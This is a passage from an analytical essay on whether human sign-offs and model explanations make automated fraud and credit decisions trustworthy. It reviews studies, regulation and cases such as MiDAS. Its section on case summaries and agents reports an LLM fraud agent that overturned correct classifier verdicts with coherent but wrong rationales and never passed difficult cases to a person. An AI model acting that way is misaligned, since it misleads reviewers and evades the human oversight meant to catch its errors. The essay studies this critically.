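In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described using the explanations differently. One said that explanations could point to data worth a closer look, but that the attention they got depended on whether they kept making sense given the analyst's experience. Another stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, and worked much faster as a result. The third carefully read and double-checked the explanations, but expected to speed up as trust grew.

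The first two judged the explanation by its plausibility and the third checked facts about the payment, so none of them tested whether the explanation was faithful.

The analysts wanted explanations they could easily compare with the rest of the data and with their team's usual practice. They also said it would help to see how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments. Nothing else on their screen provided information about the explanation method itself.

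### Sensible reasons that disagree

Fraud experts at the Dutch insurer Achmea saw explanations that looked sensible but conflicted with each other. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes work with a model for detecting fraud in sick-leave insurance. Achmea had trained the model on about 40,000 policies, only 129 of them marked as fraudulent. The model combined the votes of 50,000 decision trees.

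The researchers explained the model's scores in three ways: how much each input contributed, how the score would change if one input changed, and which short rules matched the model's behaviour for similar cases. The most important inputs were different in each explanation. The researchers thought all three might be equally valid, but that together they didn't form a coherent explanation.

Five fraud experts saw the results and were very positive, especially about the rules. Neither they nor the company's data scientists questioned whether the explanations were valid, "even when provoked". The fraud experts also mistook the model's correlations for causes.

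A faithful explanation can mislead. One rule counted an illness of less than 50 years as a sign of fraud. Every real illness is shorter than that, but the data used placeholder numbers such as 9999 for missing values. The rule appears to be about the length of the illness, but in practice it only checks whether somebody recorded the length.

This was a case study, not an experiment, and Collaris and colleagues give no counts and don't describe how they provoked the experts. The merchant's analysts gave low ratings to obvious nonsense, but at Achmea each explanation probably made sense by itself, and the only sign of a problem was that the three disagreed.

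In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, another study often cited for fraud work, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) wanted to know whether SHAP helps experts decide if an alert is correct. The study included no fraud analysts. Its participants were mostly students, and the alerts concerned incomes and school grades.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to classify certain people as earning over $50,000 a year. They judged each case without SHAP and then again with it. Their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence that SHAP had little effect than a non-significant result alone. In their written reflections, participants treated an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction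 was correct.

The second experiment had 57 participants and used predictions of maths grades. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did change the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants without an explanation mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that SHAP gave absences a large weight. An explanation can evidently change what reviewers pay attention to and record in their notes without improving their decisions.

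In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, the same researchers (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) displayed similar past cases next to the SHAP chart, with colours marking those that had turned out to be fraud. Four fraud analysts at the Dutch bank Rabobank rated the display's usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average. To test whether the display could improve decisions, the researchers used a formula in place of an analyst, so the performance figures don't measure analysts' own decisions.

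### Case summaries and agents

Some analysts now receive written summaries in place of charts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, customers whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Each week a classifier scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, of which analysts can investigate about 100. For each alert, a language model receives the ten inputs, out of 280, with the largest SHAP values and turns them into a short text. The model is instructed to cite no other inputs.

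In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as mules, up from 61% with the bank's old rules. This is mainly a result about the classifier. It compares the old rules with the complete new system, so it can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of better alerts. The evidence about the summaries themselves is feedback from analysts, who found them less tiring than charts.

The 89% also depends on the analysts' verdicts. If a persuasive summary led an analyst to confirm an innocent customer as a mule, the rate would go up. This is a real danger because most alerts at OCBC are justified, so an analyst who confirmed every one would seldom be wrong. At the merchant, by contrast, most payments in the queue were legitimate. The summaries for innocent customers matter most, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how well analysts recognise those customers.

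In other systems, a language model carries out the investigation. *FAA Framework* (2025) tested agents on credit card fraud. Investigations averaged seven steps, and 72% to 83% of the steps supported the final decision. All the evidence the agents collected got good ratings for relevance and for fitting logically with the rest of the investigation. These results measure how well the agents constructed a case, but a case that does well on them can still reach the wrong decision.

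In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators at a financial technology company rated AI-written drafts of suspicious activity reports, the documents companies file about possible money laundering. The drafts scored 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. Experienced investigators are suitable judges of these drafts, but their ratings don't measure how many errors an investigator would catch in one.

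*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* compared an agent's verdicts with the truth, using simulated payments and no analysts. On 60 uncertain cases, half of them fraudulent, the agent was right 39 times (65.0%). The classifier alone, with every score of 0.5 or more counted as fraud, was right 43 times (71.7%). The two disagreed on eight cases. The agent corrected the classifier in two and replaced a correct decision with a wrong one in the other six, often with a coherent rationale. A six-to-two split could easily be chance, so the test doesn't prove that the agent was worse than the classifier, but it offers no sign that the agent was better.

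In all eight disagreements, the classifier suspected fraud and the agent cleared the payment because it looked more like a legitimate example than a fraudulent one. One of these payments, the one discussed earlier with a score of 0.677, was fraudulent. The agent could have passed difficult cases to a person but never did. A rule that the researcher added afterwards would have sent two of the agent's errors to a reviewer. The remaining 58 cases included 19 wrong verdicts that no person would have seen.

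*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) provides evidence from a neighbouring field on how analysts react when an agent clears a case. Security analysts checked emails that users had reported as suspicious. Those who had the agent's verdicts were just as diligent as the control group about emails it labelled malicious, but when it labelled an email harmless, they agreed much more often than the control group did.

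The paper concludes that there is little point in showing analysts emails the agent considers harmless, which makes sense if the agent is rarely wrong about them. But if fraud analysts had the same habit and worked with an agent like the one in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, they would be least careful with the verdicts that were most often wrong when that agent overruled the classifier.

### How few analysts anyone has studied

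Very few fraud analysts have taken part in this research. The studies above involved three at the merchant, four at Rabobank, five at Achmea and six at the financial technology company, plus an unstated number who gave feedback at OCBC. Only the three at the merchant made decisions that researchers checked for accuracy.

In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) found a similar gap in work on language models. Three of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation contained evidence from people who used or reviewed the systems. Most of the evidence on investigation agents came from three systems, including *FAA Framework* and *Co-Investigator AI*. Gabani compiled the survey alone and doesn't claim it is exhaustive.

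The shortage has practical causes. The three analysts were the only ones available for the merchant's setting, and Chen and Talwalkar report that the analysts had to take time away from their regular work to participate. Gabani adds that companies find it hard to publish details of their defences without helping fraudsters.

With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't form separate groups, so each analyst saw every version of the screen in roughly the same order. Testing these three on thousands more payments would measure their behavior more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether other analysts behave the same way. None of these studies asked fraud analysts to flag misleading explanations mixed in with sound ones, so the analysts' hit rate and false-alarm rate on that task are unknown.

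## What a human sign-off is taken to prove

Organisations that use reviewers keep records showing that a person approved each decision. A bank or benefits office can produce this record when a customer complains or a regulator investigates. The record is evidence about the model only if reviewers who notice a problem act on it (premise 3) and reviewed cases show how the model behaves (premise 4). Several laws also treat a decision differently if a person took part in it, so a sign-off can have legal effects even when it is poor evidence.

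### Three claims behind one signature

Suppose a reviewer at the bank with the postal model signs the refusal of the man with a past default. The bank might cite her signature as evidence that the refusal was right, that a person made the decision, or that the model refuses people because of past defaults.

Whether the bank was right to refuse the applicant depends on whether he would have repaid the loan. The bank will never find out, because it didn't lend him the money. It could get some evidence by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or by giving his file to a second reviewer who can't see the model's output. The first reviewer's signature adds evidence beyond the model's output only if she formed her own view of the file.

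Whether a reviewer made the decision depends on what would have happened if she had disagreed with the model. To find out, a bank would need to know when she saw the case, what information and how much time she had, and whether she could change the result without getting into trouble. Counting reversals isn't enough, because 30 reversals in 1,000 refusals could mean that the model made 30 mistakes and reviewers caught them all, or that it made 200 and they missed 170.

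Finding out whether the model refuses people because of past defaults requires an experiment on the model, which the reviewer didn't run. Even if the refusal was right and she considered it carefully, the bank's account of its model could still be false.

### When a person's involvement changes the rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or on consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation can avoid these duties by showing that the decision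 wasn't solely automated, so it has a good reason to put a person in the process. Mistakes may be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited the use of human sign-offs to avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay, and lenders use its scores. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. Bank employees may have signed those refusals, but their signatures alone wouldn't show that they had made the decisions themselves.

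In the UK, *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone). Ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

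The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gave no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If an official confirmed every output without reading it, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated, because she had the opportunity to reject them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, explains the ordinary test for human review in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, and have the ability to influence it and the authority to alter it. She should also be trained in the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough.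 The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

The reviewer at the postal bank could appear to meet all of these conditions. She sees the file before the bank informs the man, has the authority to approve his loan, has completed the training, and reads everything. But the model based its output on his address, and the explanation gave the default as the reason. On a strict reading, she failed to take account of the factor that mattered. Her record wouldn't show this, because both she and the bank believe the factor was the default.

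Some organisations don't meet even the more visible conditions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, although the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence of inconsistent practice. More binding rules are coming. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect in February 2026, but a code of practice that courts must take into account isn't expected to take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

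### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limitations, notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to remain aware of automation bias.

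Reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer would help very little with the postal model, because both reviewers would see the same false reason and find the same default in the file.

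*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but that entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. It therefore covers the bank's loan model but generally not a merchant's card-fraud model. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a system that would otherwise be high-risk is exempt only if fraud detection is its main purpose. The exclusion doesn't affect data protection law. The ICO's draft guidance says that automatically freezing a bank account because of suspected fraud can be a significant decision.

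Systems that look for fraud in public benefits get no such exclusion. In a set of examples, the European Commission classifies a system that flags suspicious applications as high-risk, even though a human case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because a flag can already lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension. An honest applicant may go weeks without money before the handler clears them.

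Human review counts for more in other examples from the Commission. A system that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt from the high-risk rules, partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports. If handlers with long queues started to rely on the summaries alone, that justification would no longer hold, but people might not notice because the handlers would still sign the decisions.

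None of the oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market or in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged postal model indefinitely without Article 14 applying to it.

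### Whether anyone has to test the explanation

Neither Article 14 nor the UK provisions on automated decisions expressly require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful. Article 14 arguably implies this requirement, since nobody can "correctly interpret" an output with a tool that misdescribes it. But a provider could read the phrase as a duty to supply a tool and instructions for using it.

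Under a separate right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III. The postponement doesn't mention it, but does delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. AlgoSoc doubts that the right will add much to the equivalent one in the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

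Human review complicates this right. If the man asks the postal bank why it refused him, the bank could honestly answer that the main element was his past default, because that was the reviewer's reason for signing. But the model would have returned "approve" for an applicant from elsewhere with the same default. A true statement about the reviewer's reason can therefore hide the basis for the model's output. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role, which the bank would get wrong.

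The EU Court of Justice came closer to requiring faithfulness in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The GDPR entitles people in her position to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be.

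An explanation of what the company "actually applied" has to be faithful, whether or not the Court would use that word. A statement about how different data would have changed the result is also easy to check. If the postal bank told the man that he would have received the loan without the default, running the model once would show that this was false. But the judgment doesn't require the bank to run the model before answering him. An outsider may be able to check the explanation if the company claims that it would reveal a trade secret, because the company must then give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

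In a 2022 circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must still be able to validate their accuracy. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so the circular is evidence that a regulator can write such a requirement, but weaker evidence that US lenders face one now.

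### What financial supervisors expect

Financial supervisors pay more attention to whether a model works, because a bank with a bad model can lose its depositors' money. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examined the rules in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper warns that explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It also suggests that supervisors may need to accept less explainable models when these perform better, provided banks assess and manage the risks. Under that approach, a bank couldn't substitute a SHAP chart for evidence about the model.

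In their 2011 guidance on model risk (they issued new guidance in 2026), US banking agencies introduced a useful standard called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. These people need competence, incentives and influence. A loan officer who can reverse one refusal has some influence over that case, but she usually can't inspect the model or get anyone to change it, so her signature can't replace the work of the bank's model validators.

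The UK's FCA published its Mills Review of AI in retail finance in July 2026. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the review doesn't regard a "human in the loop" as a safeguard in itself. Human review works only if reviewers have the right information and can interrogate the AI's outputs, and firms will have to decide what reviewers see and how to record their challenges. Recording challenges would fill a gap, since the card-fraud analysts' doubts about absurd explanations never appeared in their decisions.

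For fraud controls, Freshfields infers that firms should be able to demonstrate better detection, triage or disruption than their existing controls provide. A thousand signed alerts wouldn't demonstrate this, because the old system produced signed alerts too. The review recommends no new AI-specific regulation, however. Even a proven improvement in fraud detection wouldn't mean the explanations were faithful, because the merchant's score could help its analysts with any explanation beside it, or with none.

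### Benefit fraud in Michigan

Public agencies have used automated fraud detection where mistakes can do far more harm than a declined card payment. In October 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS to manage unemployment benefits and identify fraud. People it wrongly accused faced demands to repay their benefits, plus penalties of up to four times the amount.

The state's unemployment agency later reviewed fraud determinations made up to August 2015. Charette (2018) reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The last column multiplies the number of determinations by the error rate.

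| How the state determined fraud | Determinations | Wrong | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The error rate was much lower when a person took part, but this doesn't prove that people prevented errors. Staff may have handled cases with better evidence, since the cases weren't assigned at random. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a few clicks. Because the review covered only findings of fraud, it doesn't show how many innocent people the staff cleared.

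Even so, a signature was weak evidence that a decision was right. A person had some part in 22,589 findings of fraud, and more than four in ten were wrong. Without the later review, the state could have cited the same cases as evidence that its staff agreed with MiDAS.

One alleged fault in the system shows how a conscientious reviewer could have confirmed an error. Claimants who sued said that the system spread a person's income evenly over a quarter, even if they had worked for only part of it. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. The system would count this as $500 a week for the whole quarter, so she would appear to have hidden wages while claiming. A reviewer who checked the total with her former employer would find it correct. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask which weeks she earned the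 money in.

### Dutch caseworkers and a score without reasons

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for a closer look. An official then reviewed the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information about why the system had given an application a high score.

One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The officials who reviewed the applications never saw this indicator, so they could not have objected to it. An accurate explanation might have prompted some of them to object, as in the bail experiment.

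In this case, the signatures couldn't have been evidence about the model under any reading of premise 4, because the officials didn't know what the model did. Their reviews may not have been good evidence about the applications either. An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" has a reason to search its paperwork for mistakes. Small mistakes are common in complicated paperwork, and each one the official found would have seemed to confirm the score.

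### A final human decision in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the department's own fairness analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups of claimants. The department considered it reasonable to keep using the model, partly on the grounds that a person always makes the final decision about a payment. The National Audit Office had noted in 2023 that the department had limited ability to test for unfair effects on protected groups.

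A final human decision can correct individual mistakes, but it can't correct a bias in who gets investigated. Take two groups of 1,000 claimants, each with 50 people committing fraud. The model flags 200 people in one group and 100 in the other, and in both cases 40 of those flagged are committing fraud. Now suppose that the reviewers are perfect:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 |
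| Fraud correctly stopped | 40 | 40 |
| Honest people investigated, then cleared | 160 | 60 |
| Share of honest people investigated | 17% | 6% |

Every signed decision is right, but honest people in group A are almost three times as likely to have their payment delayed. The reviewers see one case at a time, so they wouldn't see this disparity in their work. The department's statisticians could find it by comparing the groups, without any signatures.

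### Green's objection, and what review can still do

Departments can defend a model they know has problems by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Green (2022) objects to this defense in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people are generally unable to do what those policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and get little help from explanations.

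If reviewers do not reliably catch a system's errors, a rule requiring their oversight can do harm. It allows an agency to adopt a system that would be unacceptable on its own, on the grounds that a reviewer will catch its mistakes. When nobody does, the official who signed takes the blame, while the managers who bought the system and the company that built it can point out that a person had the final say. Elish (2019) calls the official's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

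Green would make the agency responsible for showing that the system is fit for use. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his proposal as a move from human to institutional oversight. The agency would have to justify and evaluate the system, then obtain democratic approval. It would also need evidence that any human oversight it planned to rely on works.

The main reply is that review has uses that don't depend on detecting a flawed model. A reviewer can hear from the person concerned: the cardholder can explain that the payment is for her sister's birthday, and the woman in Michigan can say which weeks she worked. A purely automated process may have no way to consider such facts, and a right to contest a decision is of little use if nobody has the power to change it.

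Reviewers can also correct false data, the one kind of error that nearly everyone caught in the FCA's credit experiment. Applicants are often best placed to spot such errors, which is another reason to let them see the data.

Review can also make someone accountable. A named official who has to give reasons can't simply tell a claimant that the computer refused her claim. But it is unfair to hold the official responsible for a false explanation that looked exactly like a true one, and disciplining the official would leave the model in place for the next reviewer.

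These replies are good reasons to keep human review, but they don't answer Green's objection to using it to justify a faulty system. A benefits office could be required both to let every claimant speak to an official who can reverse a decision and to prove that its model works before switching it on. Michigan's results make it hard to defend switching a system on without that proof and relying on staff to correct its mistakes.

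Green's proposal has its own difficulties. Legislators who approve a model after reading a summary might understand it no better than the reviewer does, so their vote could prove no more than the reviewer's signature. An agency would also struggle to provide the evidence about its reviewers. It would have to test its own caseworkers on cases with known errors, including false explanations, because published experiments on students or card-fraud analysts can't establish how well those caseworkers would do.

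## Which changes help reviewers catch misleading explanations

An agency that tested its caseworkers on false explanations might find that they missed most of them. Researchers have tried several ways to make reviewers more careful, such as showing them a counterargument or making them decide before they see the AI's answer. These experiments measured whether people rejected wrong outputs, not whether they noticed that an explanation misdescribed the model. The methods that can expose such an explanation test the model, so they rely much less on the reviewer's judgement.

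### Showing the case against an output

An explanation normally supports the output it comes with. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) added an explanation from a second model that had given the opposite answer. Their 178 online participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The main model was right on 87% of reviews in general and the second on 79%, but the study used only reviews on which they disagreed, and the main model was wrong on 8 of the 20.

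Participants who saw only the main model's explanation accepted 60.6% of its wrong answers. Those who also saw the second model's dissenting explanation accepted 49.1%. Another group saw words for and against the answer, all highlighted by the main model, and accepted 59.5%, so showing evidence on both sides wasn't enough by itself to lower acceptance much. The larger drop came either from the second model's different highlights or from participants knowing that it disagreed, and Reingold and colleagues say more studies are needed to tell which.

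Overall accuracy did not improve (57.6% with the dissenting explanation and 59.3% without it). These figures also reveal how people treated the 12 correct answers:

| | One explanation | With a dissenting explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 39% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected | 27% | 38% |
| *d′* | 0.33 | 0.33 |

People became more willing to reject the model's answers, both right and wrong, but no better at telling which were which. The merchant might still welcome this, since approving a fraudulent order costs it far more than blocking a good one. But it might get the same result by asking its analysts to be stricter.

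When two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is right more often than not, so a dissenting explanation from the weaker model will usually support the wrong answer. Reingold and colleagues also created dissent deliberately, by retraining a neural network on one review until its answer changed. This worked for roughly 80% of their test reviews, with little loss of accuracy. If a bank can produce an opposing explanation for most of its decisions, a reviewer learns very little from the fact that one exists.

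A dissenting explanation would not expose the postal model either. Suppose a second model approved the man with the past default because his debts were small. The reviewer might doubt the refusal, but she would still believe the bank's model had refused him because of the default.

Some experts may disagree with a model without being prompted to. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied it. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers evidently gave the score little weight, but this doesn't show that they were good at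 catching errors, because officers who ignored the score completely would have produced the same result.

### Loan officers and contradictory reasons

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when "encouraged to critically evaluate" AI recommendations. *The Power of Disagreement*, the study behind the report, varied what the officers saw rather than telling them to be sceptical. It compared four conditions, in which officers had limited or rich information about applicants, with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

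Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News that showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective and effective without substantially increasing how often they disagreed with the algorithm. Lu also said that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. If so, these evaluators became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, unlike the readers of hotel reviews.

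Lu attributes the improvement to cases of "self-contradiction", in which the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent. Hypothetically, an explanation might count an applicant's regular repayments in her favour but her repayment history against her. An evaluator who notices this contradiction has a good reason to open the file.

Reviewers could use the same cue to catch some unfaithful explanations. But the cue is missing from a one-line explanation such as "refused because of a past default", which has no second line to contradict it. Reviewers might also lose the cue if a language model turns a list of factors into a fluent paragraph that obscures the contradiction.

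Figures are available for a related experiment that Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1+1 > 2?*, ran with a large Asian microloan company. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

| Who evaluated the applications | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People, with about 70 facts per applicant | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the same facts | 5.2% |
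| People, with the same facts and the AI's explained advice | 3.1% |

That is 31 defaults per 1,000 loans, compared with 52 for the AI. Lu and Zhang found that people improved on the AI only when they had both the extra facts and the explanations. They suggest that the combination prompted people to rethink a case and to connect unfamiliar facts with ones the AI had overlooked. The combination also reduced a gender bias. The AI relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they are more likely to play.

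This is the most encouraging result for explanations in any of the lending or fraud studies, though a default rate can also fall because a lender approves fewer people. Lu did tell ASU News that wrongful rejections fell in the disagreement experiment without a significant increase in risky approvals. But the extra information included applicants' alcohol purchases, phone use and hospital visits, which many borrowers would not want a lender to see.

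*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that people add most when they have information the model lacks. At a lender to small businesses, loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, such as impressions from talking to an owner. They added less when they were mentally fatigued or averse to algorithms.

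All of this evidence concerns whether the lender made good loans. Lu's experiments varied whether people saw the algorithm's reasons but did not vary whether those reasons were faithful.

### Making checks cheaper or harder to skip

Reviewers may skip a check because it takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how much people overrelied on the AI. On harder ones, explanations reduced overreliance, because checking the AI's explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when people were paid more for correct answers.

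This remedy works unusually well for mazes, because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it leads out. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that most tasks fundamentally don't allow such easy verification, whatever the explanation method. A loan officer can verify that an applicant has a debt collection account, and nearly everyone in the FCA's experiment caught the false claim about one, but nobody can verify today that the applicant will repay in three years.

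Verifying an output is also different from verifying an explanation. A route through the maze is correct if it reaches the exit, even if the AI found it by a method unrelated to the explanation. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be useful to a person who only needs the right answer.

The cost-benefit argument also suggests that ordinary incentives won't lead reviewers to look for false reasons. The postal bank's reviewer gains nothing by discovering that the default played no part in a refusal she considers correct, even if she earns a bonus for correct decisions. The incentive is weaker still when errors are rare. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a formal model in which people pay less attention as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can produce worse results overall.

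If people won't check voluntarily, the software can make checking harder to avoid. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed pictures of meals to 199 crowd workers and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. The researchers tried three ways of delaying this help:

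- People had to click a button to see the suggestion and its explanation.
- People had to choose for themselves first, and could then change their answer.
- People had to wait 30 seconds.

Together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, so the least attentive members of a team might benefit least.

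Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forced pauses also reduced reliance on correct suggestions. As with dissenting explanations, the pauses may work partly by making people less willing to follow the AI in general. They can also slow reviews. The merchant's analysts took about 51 seconds per payment when they had the score, so a 30-second wait would lengthen each review by more than half unless they used the wait to read the file.

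Making reviewers decide first also leaves a record of what they thought before seeing the model's output. The postal bank could then tell whether a reviewer had changed her mind to follow the model, which it can't do with an ordinary queue. But deciding first can't expose a false reason for a refusal she agrees with. She would decide to refuse because of the past default, then see an explanation that gave the same reason.

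### Teaching reviewers what to look for

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether a short tutorial could teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews. Some participants read guidelines from scientific papers, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room. Others worked through ten examples chosen to represent the model's patterns, judging each review before seeing the correct answer, the model's answer and highlights on the words that most influenced that answer.

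Every kind of tutorial improved performance, two of them significantly in the statistical sense, but people working without the model's help still reached only about 60% accuracy, while the models exceeded 85%. When people also had the model's help after the tutorial, their accuracy rose above 70%. Lai and colleagues found that this was not significantly better than the best human performance in their earlier study, which had no tutorials. The tutorials seem to have let people do about as well with less help, since highlights alone were enough.

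The training taught people about the task and the model's patterns, but not about false explanations. It might even make false explanations more convincing. Someone who has learned from a model's highlights that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake will find the word a plausible reason for a later decision, even when it didn't affect that decision.

A better training course for premise 2 would mix faithful and unfaithful explanations, ask people to tell them apart, and then reveal the answers. Schneider and colleagues' software learned to detect altered explanations in much this way. People might learn to do the same if the unfaithful explanations contained a recognisable sign. Training would not help with the two banks, because their true and false explanations are identical.

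### Removing the cited inputs, or keeping only those

Before any reviewer sees an explanation, a bank can run the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests on it: removing the cited inputs should change the output, and retaining only those inputs should preserve it. Here are the results for the man with the past default:

| Test | Postal model | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the default, keep the address | Refuses | Approves |
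| Keep the default, draw the address from all applicants | Refuses 30% of the time | Refuses |
| Keep the default, draw the address from applicants with a default | Refuses 97% of the time | Refuses |

The removal test exposes the false explanation immediately, but the retention test does so only if the software fills in the missing address in the right way. In the last row, 29 of the 30 applicants with a default live in the refused area, so the postal model nearly always refuses and its explanation seems fine. A true explanation can also fail the removal test, as it did for the applicant whose debts alone were enough for a refusal. A bank therefore needs both tests and somebody who understands why their results might differ.

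Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, ran such tests on alerts about possible attacks on power equipment. They converted each message between machines into a short string of codes for facts such as the type of command, its length and the time since the previous message. The language model GPT-4o labelled the message normal or critical. They then asked it, in a separate request, to copy the codes that supported its label.

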